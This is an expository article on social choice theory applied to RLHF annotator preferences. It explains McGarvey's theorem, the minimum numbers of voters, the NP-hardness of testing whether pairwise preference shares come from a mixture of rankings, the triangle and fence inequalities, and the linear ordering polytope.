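# Annotators as voters: which pairwise preferences come from a mixture of rankings, and why it is hard to tell

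## Annotators, rankings and tournaments

Developers of language models use human judgement to decide which outputs a model should favour. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses from the model and marks the better one. Many annotators do this for many prompts, and they often disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision, has dealt with the same situation since the eighteenth century. In this setting, each annotator is a voter, each response is a candidate, and each comparison is a vote in an election between two candidates. An old question in the field is whether someone who knows only the results for the pairs can tell if they came from people who each hold a consistent ranking of all the candidates.

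The answer matters to anyone who wants to train on disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes representing a population by several scoring functions, each of which produces a consistent ranking.

### How annotators' comparisons reach a model

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and indicates which response they prefer. Some projects ask annotators to rank several responses, and developers often split that ranking into pairwise labels. Developers use the labels to train a reward function, which assigns a number to a prompt and response, with higher numbers for responses that people should find more desirable.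 Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high rewards.

A reward function ranks the responses to a single prompt by score. If response A scores 1.4, B scores 0.3 and C scores −0.8, the ranking is A, B, C. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would give the same ranking, because the ranking depends only on their order. The theory leaves out ties, because a tiny change in the function's parameters almost always breaks them.

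Textbook elections supply much more information than annotators do, because every voter ranks every candidate on a short, fixed list. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that each annotator sees only a small subset of the responses, that only a small subset of annotators sees any given response, and that the space of possible responses is infinite. In the public datasets that Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues used, the average number of annotators per pair was 4 in MultiPref, 3.5 in HelpSteer2 and about 7.6 in a set of Reddit summaries. MultiPref has 9,413 compared pairs for some 5,300 prompts, or fewer than two pairs per prompt on average, while even three responses make three pairs.

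The theory therefore starts from an ideal case with one prompt, a fixed list of m responses, and exact knowledge of how the whole population divides on every pair. Any difficulty that remains here cannot come from missing data.

### From rankings to shares

Suppose each annotator has a linear order of the responses, which is a complete ranking from best to worst without ties. ABC means the ranking with A first, B second and C last. An annotator who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, so no single annotator has circular preferences. There are six possible rankings of three responses and m! possible rankings of m responses, where m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m.

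The preference share p(a,b) is the fraction of annotators who prefer response a to response b. Since nobody is indifferent, p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1, so one number per pair is enough, or m(m−1)/2 numbers for m responses.

Now let a third of the annotators hold the ranking ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB.

| Ranking | Weight | A above B? | B above C? | C above A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1/3 | yes | yes | no |
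| BCA | 1/3 | no | yes | yes |
| CAB | 1/3 | yes | no | yes |
| Preference share | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Two annotators in three prefer response A to B, two in three prefer B to C, and two in three prefer C to A. If we draw an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, the arrows form a loop from A to B to C and back to A. Such a loop of majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who studied it. In this example, the majority preferences are circular even though no single annotator's preferences are.

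The triangle with its arrows is a majority tournament, a graph on the responses with one arrow per pair, pointing from the response that the majority prefers to the other. An exact tie leaves a pair without an arrow. The weighted tournament has an edge in both directions between any two responses, and the edge from a to b carries the share p(a,b). Here the edge from A to B carries 2/3 and the edge from B to A carries 1/3. Developers routinely reduce the weighted tournament to the majority tournament. According to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, typical alignment datasets collapse the votes of several annotators into a single majority label, which in the example would turn every 2/3 into a 1.

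Small samples also make the shares less accurate. Four annotators can only produce a share of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, never 2/3. If four people drawn at random from the example population compare A and B, A wins about 59% of the time, ties about 30% of the time and loses about 11% of the time.

A mixture of linear orders is a probability distribution over rankings. It gives each ranking σ a weight w(σ) of at least zero, the weights sum to one, and it induces the shares by addition:

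p(a,b) = the sum of w(σ) over all rankings σ that place a above b.

For a finite group of annotators, w(σ) is the fraction who hold σ. Economists call such a mixture a random utility model and use it to explain how often people choose one product over another. A weighted tournament is realizable if some mixture of linear orders induces exactly its shares. The example is realizable because it started from a mixture.

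A mixture's shares can be calculated by addition, but recovering the mixture from its shares is less direct, because different mixtures can induce the same shares. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, give an example with four items. Item 1 has a share of 0.9 against each of the others, items 2 and 3 split evenly, and items 2 and 3 each have a share of 0.9 against item 4. One mixture that fits puts weight 0.5 on the ranking 1234, 0.4 on 1324 and 0.1 on 4321. Another puts 0.4 on 1234, 0.5 on 1324 and 0.1 on 4231, and any blend of the two also gives the same six shares. The shares therefore don't determine whether the dissenting tenth of the population prefers item 3 to item 2 or the reverse.

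None of this would be a problem if the individual rankings were available, but often they are not. Aledo and colleagues mention privacy policies, anonymised click logs and crowdsourcing platforms that hand out work in very small tasks, all of which leave only totals for the pairs. From these totals, one can at best find a mixture that reproduces the shares, and it may not be the true one.

### Which majorities, and which exact shares?

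Every majority tournament can arise from annotators who each hold a linear order, as David McGarvey proved in 1953. The question of which weighted tournaments are realizable, that is, which exact shares can arise, has no known easy answer that covers every m.

The two questions can have different answers even with three responses. The shares of 2/3 in the example's cycle are realizable. If each share is raised to 1, the majority tournament stays the same, but the shares are no longer realizable, because every annotator would have to place A above B, B above C and C above A, which no linear order allows.

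With three responses, one can work out by hand the boundary between realizable and unrealizable tournaments. This is harder with more responses, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports doubts that anyone could find a tractable set of conditions valid for every number of alternatives. Deciding whether a given weighted tournament is realizable is called the membership problem because, in geometric terms, each tournament is a point in space and the question is whether that point belongs to the set of realizable ones.

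### What "hard" means

Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how the number of computing steps grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Researchers usually treat problems in P as feasible and the rest as infeasible. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, concedes that this is not literally right, since an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps is useless even for n = 10, but defends it as a thesis about natural problems.

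NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "not polynomial".) For example, 89 is a certificate that 8,633 is composite, meaning a product of two smaller whole numbers. However long it took to find 89, a single division confirms that 8,633 = 89 × 97. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question, but most complexity theorists believe they are not.

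A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if it is also in NP. To show that a problem is NP-hard, one usually takes a problem already known to be NP-hard and shows how a fast algorithm for the new problem would yield a fast algorithm for the known one.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues proved that the membership problem is NP-hard. It is also in NP, because a mixture that produces the given preferences can serve as a short certificate, written as a list of rankings with their weights. In the running example the list has three entries, and anyone can check it with three additions. For larger tournaments, a theorem of Carathéodory in geometry implies that if any mixture works, one with at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 of the m! possible rankings does too. For ten responses, that means at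 most 46 rankings out of 3,628,800. The weights can also have short descriptions, since they solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (2026) uses the same theorem on a related membership problem, about the probabilities that several events occur together, and concludes that it is NP-complete.

The membership problem for rankings is NP-complete under Cook's original 1971 definition. The 2025 proof assumes a fast algorithm for membership and calls it many times, which Cook's definition allows. The proof does not establish NP-completeness under Richard Karp's definition, which later became standard and requires translating each instance of the old problem into one instance of the new one. For practical purposes the difference hardly matters, because under either definition a polynomial-time algorithm for membership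 would prove P = NP.

Certificates of this kind can only show that a tournament is realizable. A tournament may be unrealizable for an obvious reason, as with the three shares of 1, but researchers do not expect every unrealizable tournament to have a short, checkable proof that it is unrealizable. If they all did, every problem in NP would have short proofs for "no" as well as for "yes", which Cook says the field believes is false.

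One could also use brute force, treating the weight of each ranking as an unknown and checking whether some choice of weights satisfies all the equations for the shares. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in time polynomial in the program's size, but the program has m! unknowns. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, calculate that for 13 alternatives the list of all rankings, at one bit per pairwise comparison, takes up about 60.7 gigabytes, although the input is only 78 shares. For three or four responses, the list is trivially small. NP-hardness concerns how the worst cases grow with m, so it does not make small cases difficult.

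### Deciding and finding

Finding a mixture, which means writing down its rankings and weights, can be harder than deciding whether one exists. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a number is composite, but nobody knows one that finds the factors on an ordinary computer. For NP-complete problems, however, Cook notes that a fast procedure for deciding would also give a fast procedure for finding.

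If the preference shares come from annotators who each hold a linear order, the annotators' own rankings form a mixture that produces those shares. The answer to the decision problem is then always "yes", so the task that matters for preference data is finding a mixture. This remains hard even when a mixture is guaranteed to exist. Suppose an algorithm could find a mixture in polynomial time whenever one exists. We could run it on any weighted tournament, stop it at the time limit that suffices for realizable tournaments, and check by addition whether its output reproduces the shares. The tournament is realizable exactly when the algorithm finishes in time and its output passes this check. The algorithm would therefore solve the membership problem, which is why the 2025 hardness result covers finding as well as deciding.

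## 1785 to 1964, and after: every pattern of majorities can arise

The cycle in the previous section goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on probability and majority decisions. As Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan note in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are enough to produce it. Two voters are not enough, because a majority of two requires both to agree, and one person's ranking contains no cycle.

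Condorcet's example covers one of many circular patterns. The majority can favor either response in a pair, which gives 8 possible majority tournaments on three responses, 64 on four and about 35 trillion on ten. McGarvey (1953) showed in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* how to produce every one.

### Two annotators for each arrow

McGarvey's proof is a recipe for building the group. Start with the arrows that the majorities should produce. For each arrow from a to b, add two annotators. Call the other responses c₁, c₂, …, cᵣ in any fixed order, where r = m − 2. The two annotators have these rankings:

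- a, b, c₁, c₂, …, cᵣ
- cᵣ, …, c₂, c₁, a, b

Both annotators prefer a to b, but they disagree on every other pair. The first ranks a and b above all the other responses, the second ranks them below, and the two put the other responses in opposite orders. Together they add two votes to a's lead over b and change no other lead. Once every arrow has its two annotators, the intended winner of each pair leads by exactly two votes, which proves the theorem. The construction can also produce ties, since a pair with no annotators of its own stays tied.

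*Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) uses the term "McGarvey pair" for two such rankings. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues rely on the same construction in their 2025 hardness proof.

For Condorcet's cycle, the rankings added are ABC and CAB for the arrow from A to B, BCA and ABC for the arrow from B to C, and CAB and BCA for the arrow from C to A. The six annotators are Condorcet's three voters, each counted twice, and the majority for each arrow is 4 votes to 2.

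With four responses, there are six arrows and twelve annotators. The tournament built in the table has a loop from A to B to C to D and back to A, plus arrows from A to C and from B to D.

| Arrow | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | ABCD | DCAB |
| B to C | BCAD | DABC |
| C to D | CDAB | BACD |
| D to A | DABC | CBDA |
| A to C | ACBD | DBAC |
| B to D | BDAC | CABD |

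Both annotators in the first row prefer A to B, as does one in each of the other five rows, so A beats B by 7 votes to 5. The same count gives a 7 to 5 majority for each of the other arrows.

In general, the recipe needs m(m−1) annotators, two for each arrow. The winner of each pair receives half of the votes plus one, which is a share of

1/2 + 1/(m(m−1)).

This share is 66.7% for three responses, 58.3% for four, 51.1% (46 of 90 votes) for ten, and just over 50.01% for a hundred.

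If majority labels form a cycle, that is not evidence that any individual annotator was inconsistent, because by the theorem some population of people with linear orders produces exactly those labels. *Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai, 2004) extends the theorem beyond simple majority to a wide class of voting rules that treat all candidates alike and never count extra support against a candidate, under a condition on each individual's voting power.

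### How large the majorities can be

McGarvey's recipe often produces weaker majorities than necessary. Three annotators with the rankings ABCD, DABC and CBDA give the same four-response tournament as the twelve in the table, but with majorities of 2 to 1 instead of 7 to 5. No group of annotators could produce this tournament with all six majority shares above 2/3, because it contains a three-way cycle and the triangle inequality, explained in the next section, limits the shares on such a cycle.

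In 2009, Shepardson and Tovey defined the predictability of a majority tournament as the largest share α for which some population produces the tournament with at least α of the votes agreeing with each arrow. It equals 1 when the tournament has no cycle and is at most 2/3 otherwise. They found a tournament on eight responses with a predictability of 13/20, and no tournament on fewer responses has a predictability below 2/3.

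For large m, narrow majorities are nearly always unavoidable. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan credit Alon (2002) and Mala (1999) with the result that the predictability of almost all tournaments tends to 1/2. A counting argument explains why. Suppose a fair coin toss decides the direction of each of the N = m(m−1)/2 arrows. Any particular ranking then agrees with about half of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it agrees with a share of at least 1/2 + ε is at most e^(−2ε²N). There are m! rankings, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with that many arrows is at most m! · e^(−2ε²N). For a fixed ε, this bound shrinks towards zero as m grows, because N grows like m² and log m! only like m log m.

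A mixture cannot agree with more arrows on average than the best ranking in it. So if no ranking agrees with a fraction 1/2 + ε of the arrows, every mixture leaves at least one arrow with a share below 1/2 + ε. With 1,000 responses, the calculation shows that for all but a tiny fraction of tournaments, no mixture gives every pair a majority of 58% or more. McGarvey's theorem covers every tournament only because it allows arbitrarily small majorities.

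### How many annotators are necessary

Richard Stearns showed in 1959 that m + 2 annotators suffice, down from McGarvey's m(m−1). *A Note on the Voting Problem* (Fiol, 2012) lowers the bound slightly to m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a hundred responses, the three bounds are 9,900, 102 and 95. Paul Erdős and Leo Moser proved in 1964 that a constant times m/log m annotators suffice, which is fewer still when m is large. Fiol notes that their method, unlike McGarvey's and Stearns's, does not give an explicit set of voters.

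The order of growth m/log m is the best possible. Stearns had already shown that, for large m, some patterns (including patterns with ties) need more than 0.55 m/log m voters. Counting again shows why, since k annotators can submit at most (m!)^k different lists of rankings, while there are 2^(m(m−1)/2) majority tournaments. If the second number exceeds the first, the annotators cannot produce every tournament. For a hundred responses, the second number is larger with nine annotators but not with ten.

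The smallest number of annotators that can produce a given tournament is always odd. When the number is even, every lead is even, so each winner leads by at least two votes, and any one annotator can leave without changing the direction of an arrow. Ten therefore can't be the smallest number for any tournament, and some tournament on a hundred responses requires at least 11 annotators.

### From arrows to vote margins

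McGarvey's theorem covers only which option wins each pair. Debord (1987), in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*, extended it to the size of each win. The margin of a over b is the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, states the combined result as the McGarvey–Debord theorem. Given any whole-number margins that are all even or all odd, the theorem guarantees that some group of voters produces them.

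The condition is necessary because, if x of k annotators prefer a to b, the margin is x − (k − x) = 2x − k, which has the same parity as k.

It is also sufficient. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) gives the construction for even margins, which uses x copies of an arrow's McGarvey pair to produce a margin of 2x. For odd margins, the construction starts with a single annotator, whose ranking can be anything and contributes a margin of 1 or −1 to each pair. The remaining margins are all even, so McGarvey pairs can supply them.

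Suppose A should beat B by 5 votes, B should beat C by 3 and C should beat A by 1. After one annotator with the ranking ABC, these margins still need to rise by 4, 2 and 2. Each McGarvey pair adds 2 to one margin, so the first margin needs two pairs and the others need one each, which brings the total to nine annotators. Four of them have the ranking ABC, three CAB and two BCA. A then beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3 and C beats A by 5 to 4.

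Since Debord's theorem allows almost any margins, it may seem to settle which preference shares are possible as well. It does not, because it leaves the number of annotators free. With k annotators and a margin of d, the winner's share is

1/2 + d/(2k),

so the same margin means a large share in a small group and a small share in a large one.

Suppose we want each arrow of Condorcet's cycle to win 90% of the votes. Ten annotators would have to split 9 to 1 on every pair, a margin of 8. Debord's construction produces margins of 8, but it uses 24 annotators, who split 16 to 8, so each arrow wins only 2/3 of the votes. With this construction, margins ten times as large would take ten times as many annotators, so the share would stay at 2/3.

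Only the relative sizes of the margins carry over to shares. For any list of shares, if we shrink every share's distance from 1/2 by the same large enough factor, the result is realizable. Debord's theorem does not determine how much shrinking a given list needs, or whether it needs any. That is the question of exact shares, and we cannot answer it while leaving the number of annotators open.

### Groups of two and three

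Another restriction is to fix the number of annotators at a small k and ask which majority patterns they can produce. The graph of majority arrows that k voters produce, with no arrow where they tie, is called a k-majority digraph. *It Only Takes a Few* (Brandt, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2013) gives the answer for three voters and restates a 1941 theorem by Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller in terms of two voters. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) extends the work with computer searches. The research began with the question of whether voting rules remain hard to compute when there are few voters. It assumes that the same k people judge every pair, which is unusual in annotation projects.

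With two annotators, an arrow means that both agree, and a missing arrow means that they disagree, so the pair is tied. A graph can come from two annotators exactly when its arrows are transitive and all the tied pairs can be given new arrows that are transitive among themselves. Arrows are transitive if arrows from a to b and from b to c always come with an arrow from a to c. One annotator's ranking then consists of the original arrows plus the new ones, and the other's is the same but with the new arrows reversed.

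The second condition excludes some transitive graphs. Take six responses A₁, A₂, A₃, B₁, B₂ and B₃, with an arrow from each A to the two Bs with different numbers, and ties everywhere else. No two arrows follow one another, so the graph is transitive. Because Aᵢ and Bᵢ are tied for each number i, one of the two annotators must rank Bᵢ above Aᵢ. There are three such pairs, so one annotator must do this for at least two of them, say 1 and 2. That annotator ranks B₁ above A₁, A₁ above B₂ (because of the arrow), B₂ above A₂, and A₂ above B₁ (again because of the arrow). This is a cycle, so it can't be part of a ranking.

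With three annotators, the third settles any disagreement between the first two. A tournament can come from three annotators exactly when its arrows can be split into two sets, one on which the first two annotators agree and one that the third decides. The first set must be transitive. The second must contain no cycle, since the third annotator's ranking includes all of it, and it must become transitive when some of its arrows are reversed, so that the first two annotators can disagree about it consistently. In Condorcet's example, ABC and CAB agree only that A is above B, and the third annotator, with the ranking BCA, decides the other two pairs.

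A fast algorithm can recognise the graphs that two voters produce. For each fixed number of voters above two, Bachmeier and colleagues left open whether such an algorithm exists.

### Computing the smallest number

To find the smallest number of voters in practice, Bachmeier and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. For a given number of voters k, each variable records whether a particular voter ranks one candidate above another. Some conditions force each voter's preferences to form a linear order, and the rest require a majority of voters to agree with each arrow. Any solution gives the k rankings, and a proof that none exists shows that k voters are too few.

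This was much faster than testing the three-voter condition directly. A program that tried the possible splits of the arrows took 530 seconds on average for random tournaments with eight candidates, which have 28 arrows and about 268 million splits. The SAT solver took less than a tenth of a second, and 12.5 seconds for 100 candidates. Five voters were harder, with the average time rising from about half a second at 20 candidates to 19 seconds at 23.

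Bachmeier and colleagues checked every tournament with up to ten candidates. Three voters are enough to produce any tournament with up to seven candidates, and five are enough for any with up to ten. There are 6,880 tournaments on eight candidates, counting those that differ only in the candidates' names as one, and 96 of them need five voters.

Very few voters are needed to reproduce the majorities in real preference data. PrefLib, a public library of preferences about subjects such as films, sushi and elections, contained 354 tournaments at the time, from groups of between 4 and 44,000 voters. Of these, 294 had no cycle, so a single ranking reproduces each of them. Of the other 60, 58 need three voters and one, with 240 candidates, needs five. The solver did not finish within a day on the last, which has 242 candidates. Graphs with ties sometimes needed more voters, up to eight among the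 85 cases that the solver could handle.

The researchers also generated random tournaments. With 21 candidates, tournaments whose arrows were set by coin toss needed 5 voters on average. When 51 simulated voters had rankings scattered around a common reference ranking, 3 voters were enough to reproduce their majorities. None of this tests language model annotators, but it suggests that the complicated patterns McGarvey's theorem allows are uncommon when people's preferences partly agree.

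Counting arguments guarantee that five voters cannot produce every tournament, but small examples were hard to find. One candidate was the Paley tournament on 23 responses, on which the solver ran for six weeks without an answer. Its responses are numbered from 0 to 22, and i beats j whenever j − i is a nonzero square modulo 23, so each response beats exactly eleven others. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, showed that no five voters produce it, using a search that exploits its symmetry and took 22 hours on a laptop. They also found examples with 22 responses and showed that five voters suffice for every tournament with up to twelve. The smallest tournament that five voters cannot produce therefore has between 13 and 22 responses.

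A small group of voters can also fail to produce majorities that a larger group can, even when the small group could match the vote share on any single pair. In one tournament, eleven responses sit in a circle and each beats those 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 places ahead of it. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan give six voters who produce this tournament, with each of the 55 pairs decided by 4 votes to 2. Three voters who split 2 to 1 would give the same share of 2/3 on a pair, but Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan proved that no three rankings produce all these majorities.

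## 1953 to 1992: which exact shares come from rankings

With no limit on the number of annotators, a population can hold any rankings in any proportions. Which exact shares can such populations produce? Economists and psychologists call this the binary choice problem. *Facets of the linear ordering polytope* (Doignon, Fiorini and Joret, 2005) traces it to the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1953 and to a 1960 paper by Henry Block and the economist Jacob Marschak.

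These researchers wanted to explain why a person who faces the same two options several times does not always choose the same one. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* describes one model in which the person always has some ranking in mind, but the ranking can change. When an interviewer asks about a pair, the person chooses the option ranked higher at that moment, and many interviews give the frequency of each choice. The same mathematics applies to annotators, except that the distribution over rankings then describes disagreement between people instead of one person's changing preferences.

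Economists usually started from utilities, which are numbers for how much someone values each option. In a random utility model, the utilities vary by chance and may depend on one another in any way, and p(a,b) is the probability that a's utility exceeds b's. Block and Marschak showed that, if exact ties have probability zero, such a model is equivalent to a mixture of linear orders. Each draw of the utilities ranks the options, and a ranking's weight is the total probability of the draws that produce it. *Probabilising the consumer*, a history of these ideas, discusses Marschak's attempts to find axioms for probabilistic choice alongside the work of the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Richard Quandt.

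Researchers wanted a list of conditions they could check using only the choice frequencies. The Block–Marschak inequalities are such a list when researchers observe choices from every possible menu, as Chang and colleagues note, but finding one for pairs alone turned out to be harder.

### The triangle inequality

Take three responses a, b and c. A ranking can satisfy at most two of the preferences "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", because all three together would form a loop. If each annotator satisfies at most two, the average over all annotators is also at most two, so

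p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2.

The same holds for the loop in the opposite direction. Since p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1, the two conditions together mean the sum for either direction must lie between 1 and 2.

The condition for the opposite direction can also take the form

p(a,c) ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c),

which has the same form as the rule that the direct route between two places is never longer than a detour. This explains the name "triangle inequality". Another rearrangement gives a weak kind of transitivity for populations, p(a,c) ≥ p(a,b) + p(b,c) − 1. If 90% of annotators prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, at least 70% must prefer a to c.

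In Condorcet's cycle, each arrow has a share of 2/3, so the sum is 2, the largest possible value. Every annotator must then agree with exactly two of the three arrows, which leaves only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each arrow fails in just one of these rankings, so the only mixture that gives these shares has a weight of 1/3 on each ranking. A cycle with three shares of 0.7 is impossible, because the sum would be 2.1. The 2/3 limit on cyclic majorities in the previous section comes from this bound on the sum.

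Estimates from small samples can break the rule even when the population obeys it. Suppose all three true shares are 2/3 and a new random sample of four annotators judges each pair. The estimated shares then sum to more than 2 about 39% of the time. The sum cannot exceed 2 if the same annotators judge all three pairs and each holds a linear order, because the estimated shares then come from those annotators' own rankings.

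Longer loops give no new conditions. A ranking can satisfy at most three of the four preferences in a loop from a to b to c to d and back to a, so the four shares can sum to at most 3. But this already follows from the triangle inequalities

p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2 and p(a,c) + p(c,d) + p(d,a) ≤ 2.

If we add them, p(c,a) and p(a,c) together contribute 1, which leaves at most 3 for the loop. We can cut loops of any length into triangles in this way.

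### Six responses that break the pattern

With up to five responses, the tournament is realizable if the triangle inequalities hold for all triples. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) credits this theorem to Dridi (1980), who also showed that it fails for every larger number of responses.

A counterexample with six responses, a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃, shows why. Every annotator prefers each b to the two a's whose numbers differ from its own, and annotators split evenly on every other pair. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer the row's response to the column's.

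| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b₁ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| b₃ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |

Every triangle inequality holds. All the unanimous preferences go from a b to an a, so no two can be consecutive in a loop. A loop of three therefore contains at most one share of 1, and the other two shares are at most 1/2 each, so the three sum to at most 2.

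The shares p(a₁,b₁), p(a₂,b₂) and p(a₃,b₃) are each 1/2, so they sum to 3/2. If an annotator prefers a₁ to b₁ and a₂ to b₂, then like everyone else they also prefer b₁ to a₂ and b₂ to a₁. These preferences form a loop from a₁ to b₁ to a₂ to b₂ and back to a₁, which no ranking allows. The same argument applies to the other pairs of indices, so each annotator can prefer aᵢ to bᵢ for at most one i. If the three shares came from rankings, they would therefore sum to at most 1, so the tournament is not realizable.

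It contains no Condorcet cycle either, since the only majorities favour b's over a's. We can remove the ties between aᵢ and bᵢ by lowering each p(aᵢ,bᵢ) to 0.45. Every b then beats every a, and the triangle inequalities still hold, but the three shares sum to 1.35, which is still more than rankings allow. A tournament can therefore have no Condorcet cycle and still not come from any mixture of rankings.

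The previous section left open how far a given list of shares has to shrink towards 1/2 before it becomes realizable. For this tournament we can calculate the answer. It becomes realizable when each share's distance from 1/2 shrinks to 5/6 of its original size, so that the unanimous preferences drop to 11/12, or about 92%. One mixture that achieves this gives half of the weight to rankings of the form

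b₂, b₃, a₁, b₁, a₂, a₃

and half to rankings of the form

b₃, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃,

with each half spread evenly over the six ways of reassigning the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The inequality in the next part shows that no smaller amount of shrinking is enough. For comparison, a Condorcet cycle with shares of 90% has to shrink much further, to 5/12 of the original distance.

### Fence inequalities

The argument about the six responses assumed that some preferences were unanimous. A fence inequality drops this assumption by subtracting the share of annotators who disagree. Take k pairs of responses, (a₁,b₁) to (aₖ,bₖ), all 2k of them different. The fence inequality is

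the sum of p(aᵢ,bᵢ) over all i − the sum of p(aᵢ,bⱼ) over all i ≠ j ≤ 1.

To see why it holds, consider one ranking and let r be the number of pairs in which it places aᵢ above bᵢ. For any two of these r pairs, say i and j, the ranking must also place aᵢ above bⱼ or aⱼ above bᵢ, since otherwise the four responses would form the loop from the counterexample. There are r(r−1)/2 ways to choose two of the r pairs, so the second sum is at least that large. The left side is therefore at most

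r − r(r−1)/2,

which is 0, 1, 1, 0 and −2 for r = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and smaller still for larger r. It never exceeds 1 for any ranking, so it cannot exceed 1 on average. In the six-response example, the first sum is 3/2 and the second is 0.

Since −p(aᵢ,bⱼ) equals p(bⱼ,aᵢ) − 1, we can rewrite the inequality without minus signs. For three pairs, it then means that a ranking can satisfy at most seven of nine preferences: the three of the form "aᵢ over bᵢ" and the six of the form "bⱼ over aᵢ" with i ≠ j. To produce the tournament in the table, rankings would have to satisfy seven and a half of these on average.

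With two pairs, the fence inequality is the sum of two triangle inequalities, p(a₁,b₁) ≤ p(a₁,b₂) + p(b₂,b₁) and p(a₂,b₂) ≤ p(a₂,b₁) + p(b₁,b₂). The smallest fence that gives a new condition has three pairs, so it needs six responses, which agrees with Dridi's theorem.

Two groups discovered the fence inequalities independently. The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne and his co-author Cohen described them in a 1978 manuscript, which they published only in 1990. Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard Reinelt published them in 1985 while working on optimisation.

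It is less clear who first showed that the triangle inequalities are not enough. According to Doignon and colleagues, researchers once thought that the most obvious conditions were the only ones. The subtitle of Cohen and Falmagne's manuscript, "A counterexample to a conjecture of Marschak", is good evidence that they had a counterexample by 1978. But Megiddo (1977) had already studied the same mixtures in *Mixtures of order matrices and generalized order matrices*, and the economists Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter could also have been first.

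### The linear ordering polytope

Megiddo also turned the search for conditions into a geometry problem. If we list one preference share per pair, each weighted tournament becomes a point in a space with m(m−1)/2 dimensions. A single ranking is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. A mixture is a weighted average of such points, so the realizable tournaments fill a polytope (a solid with flat sides) that has one corner for each of the m! rankings. This is called the linear ordering polytope.

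With three responses, every possible tournament is a point in a cube with coordinates p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A), each between 0 and 1. Six of the cube's eight corners are rankings. The other two, (1,1,1) and (0,0,0), are the two directions of the loop. The triangle inequalities cut off these two corners along planes that pass through the neighbouring corners. The cuts create no new corners, so the remaining shape is exactly the set of mixtures of the six rankings. It has eight triangular faces and takes up two-thirds of the cube. Condorcet's cycle with shares of 2/3 lies at the centre of one of the two cut faces.

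For m responses, the polytope has the full dimension m(m−1)/2. Swapping two neighbouring responses in a ranking changes only one coordinate of its point. Each coordinate has such a swap, so the polytope extends in every direction.

A facet is one of the flat sides of highest dimension, like a face of the cube. Each facet corresponds to one linear inequality, and together these inequalities are the shortest complete list of conditions for being realizable. The conditions p(a,b) ≥ 0 define facets for every m, and so do the triangle inequalities when there are at least three responses. Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt proved that a fence inequality with three or more pairs also defines a facet, for any m large enough to contain its responses, so it does not follow from the other conditions.

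The triangle inequalities exclude every circular pattern in which all shares are 0 or 1, because any tournament with a loop contains a loop of three. The rankings are therefore the only corners with whole-number coordinates. From six responses on, there are also corners with fractional coordinates, and the tournament in the table is one of them. If its unanimous shares stay fixed and every triangle inequality that it meets with equality remains an equality, p(a₁,b₁) must equal p(a₁,a₂), and p(a₂,b₂) must equal p(a₂,a₁), so p(a₁,b₁) and p(a₂,b₂) sum to 1. The same holds for the other two pairs of indices, so p(a₁,b₁), p(a₂,b₂) and p(a₃,b₃) must all be 1/2, which determines the remaining shares.

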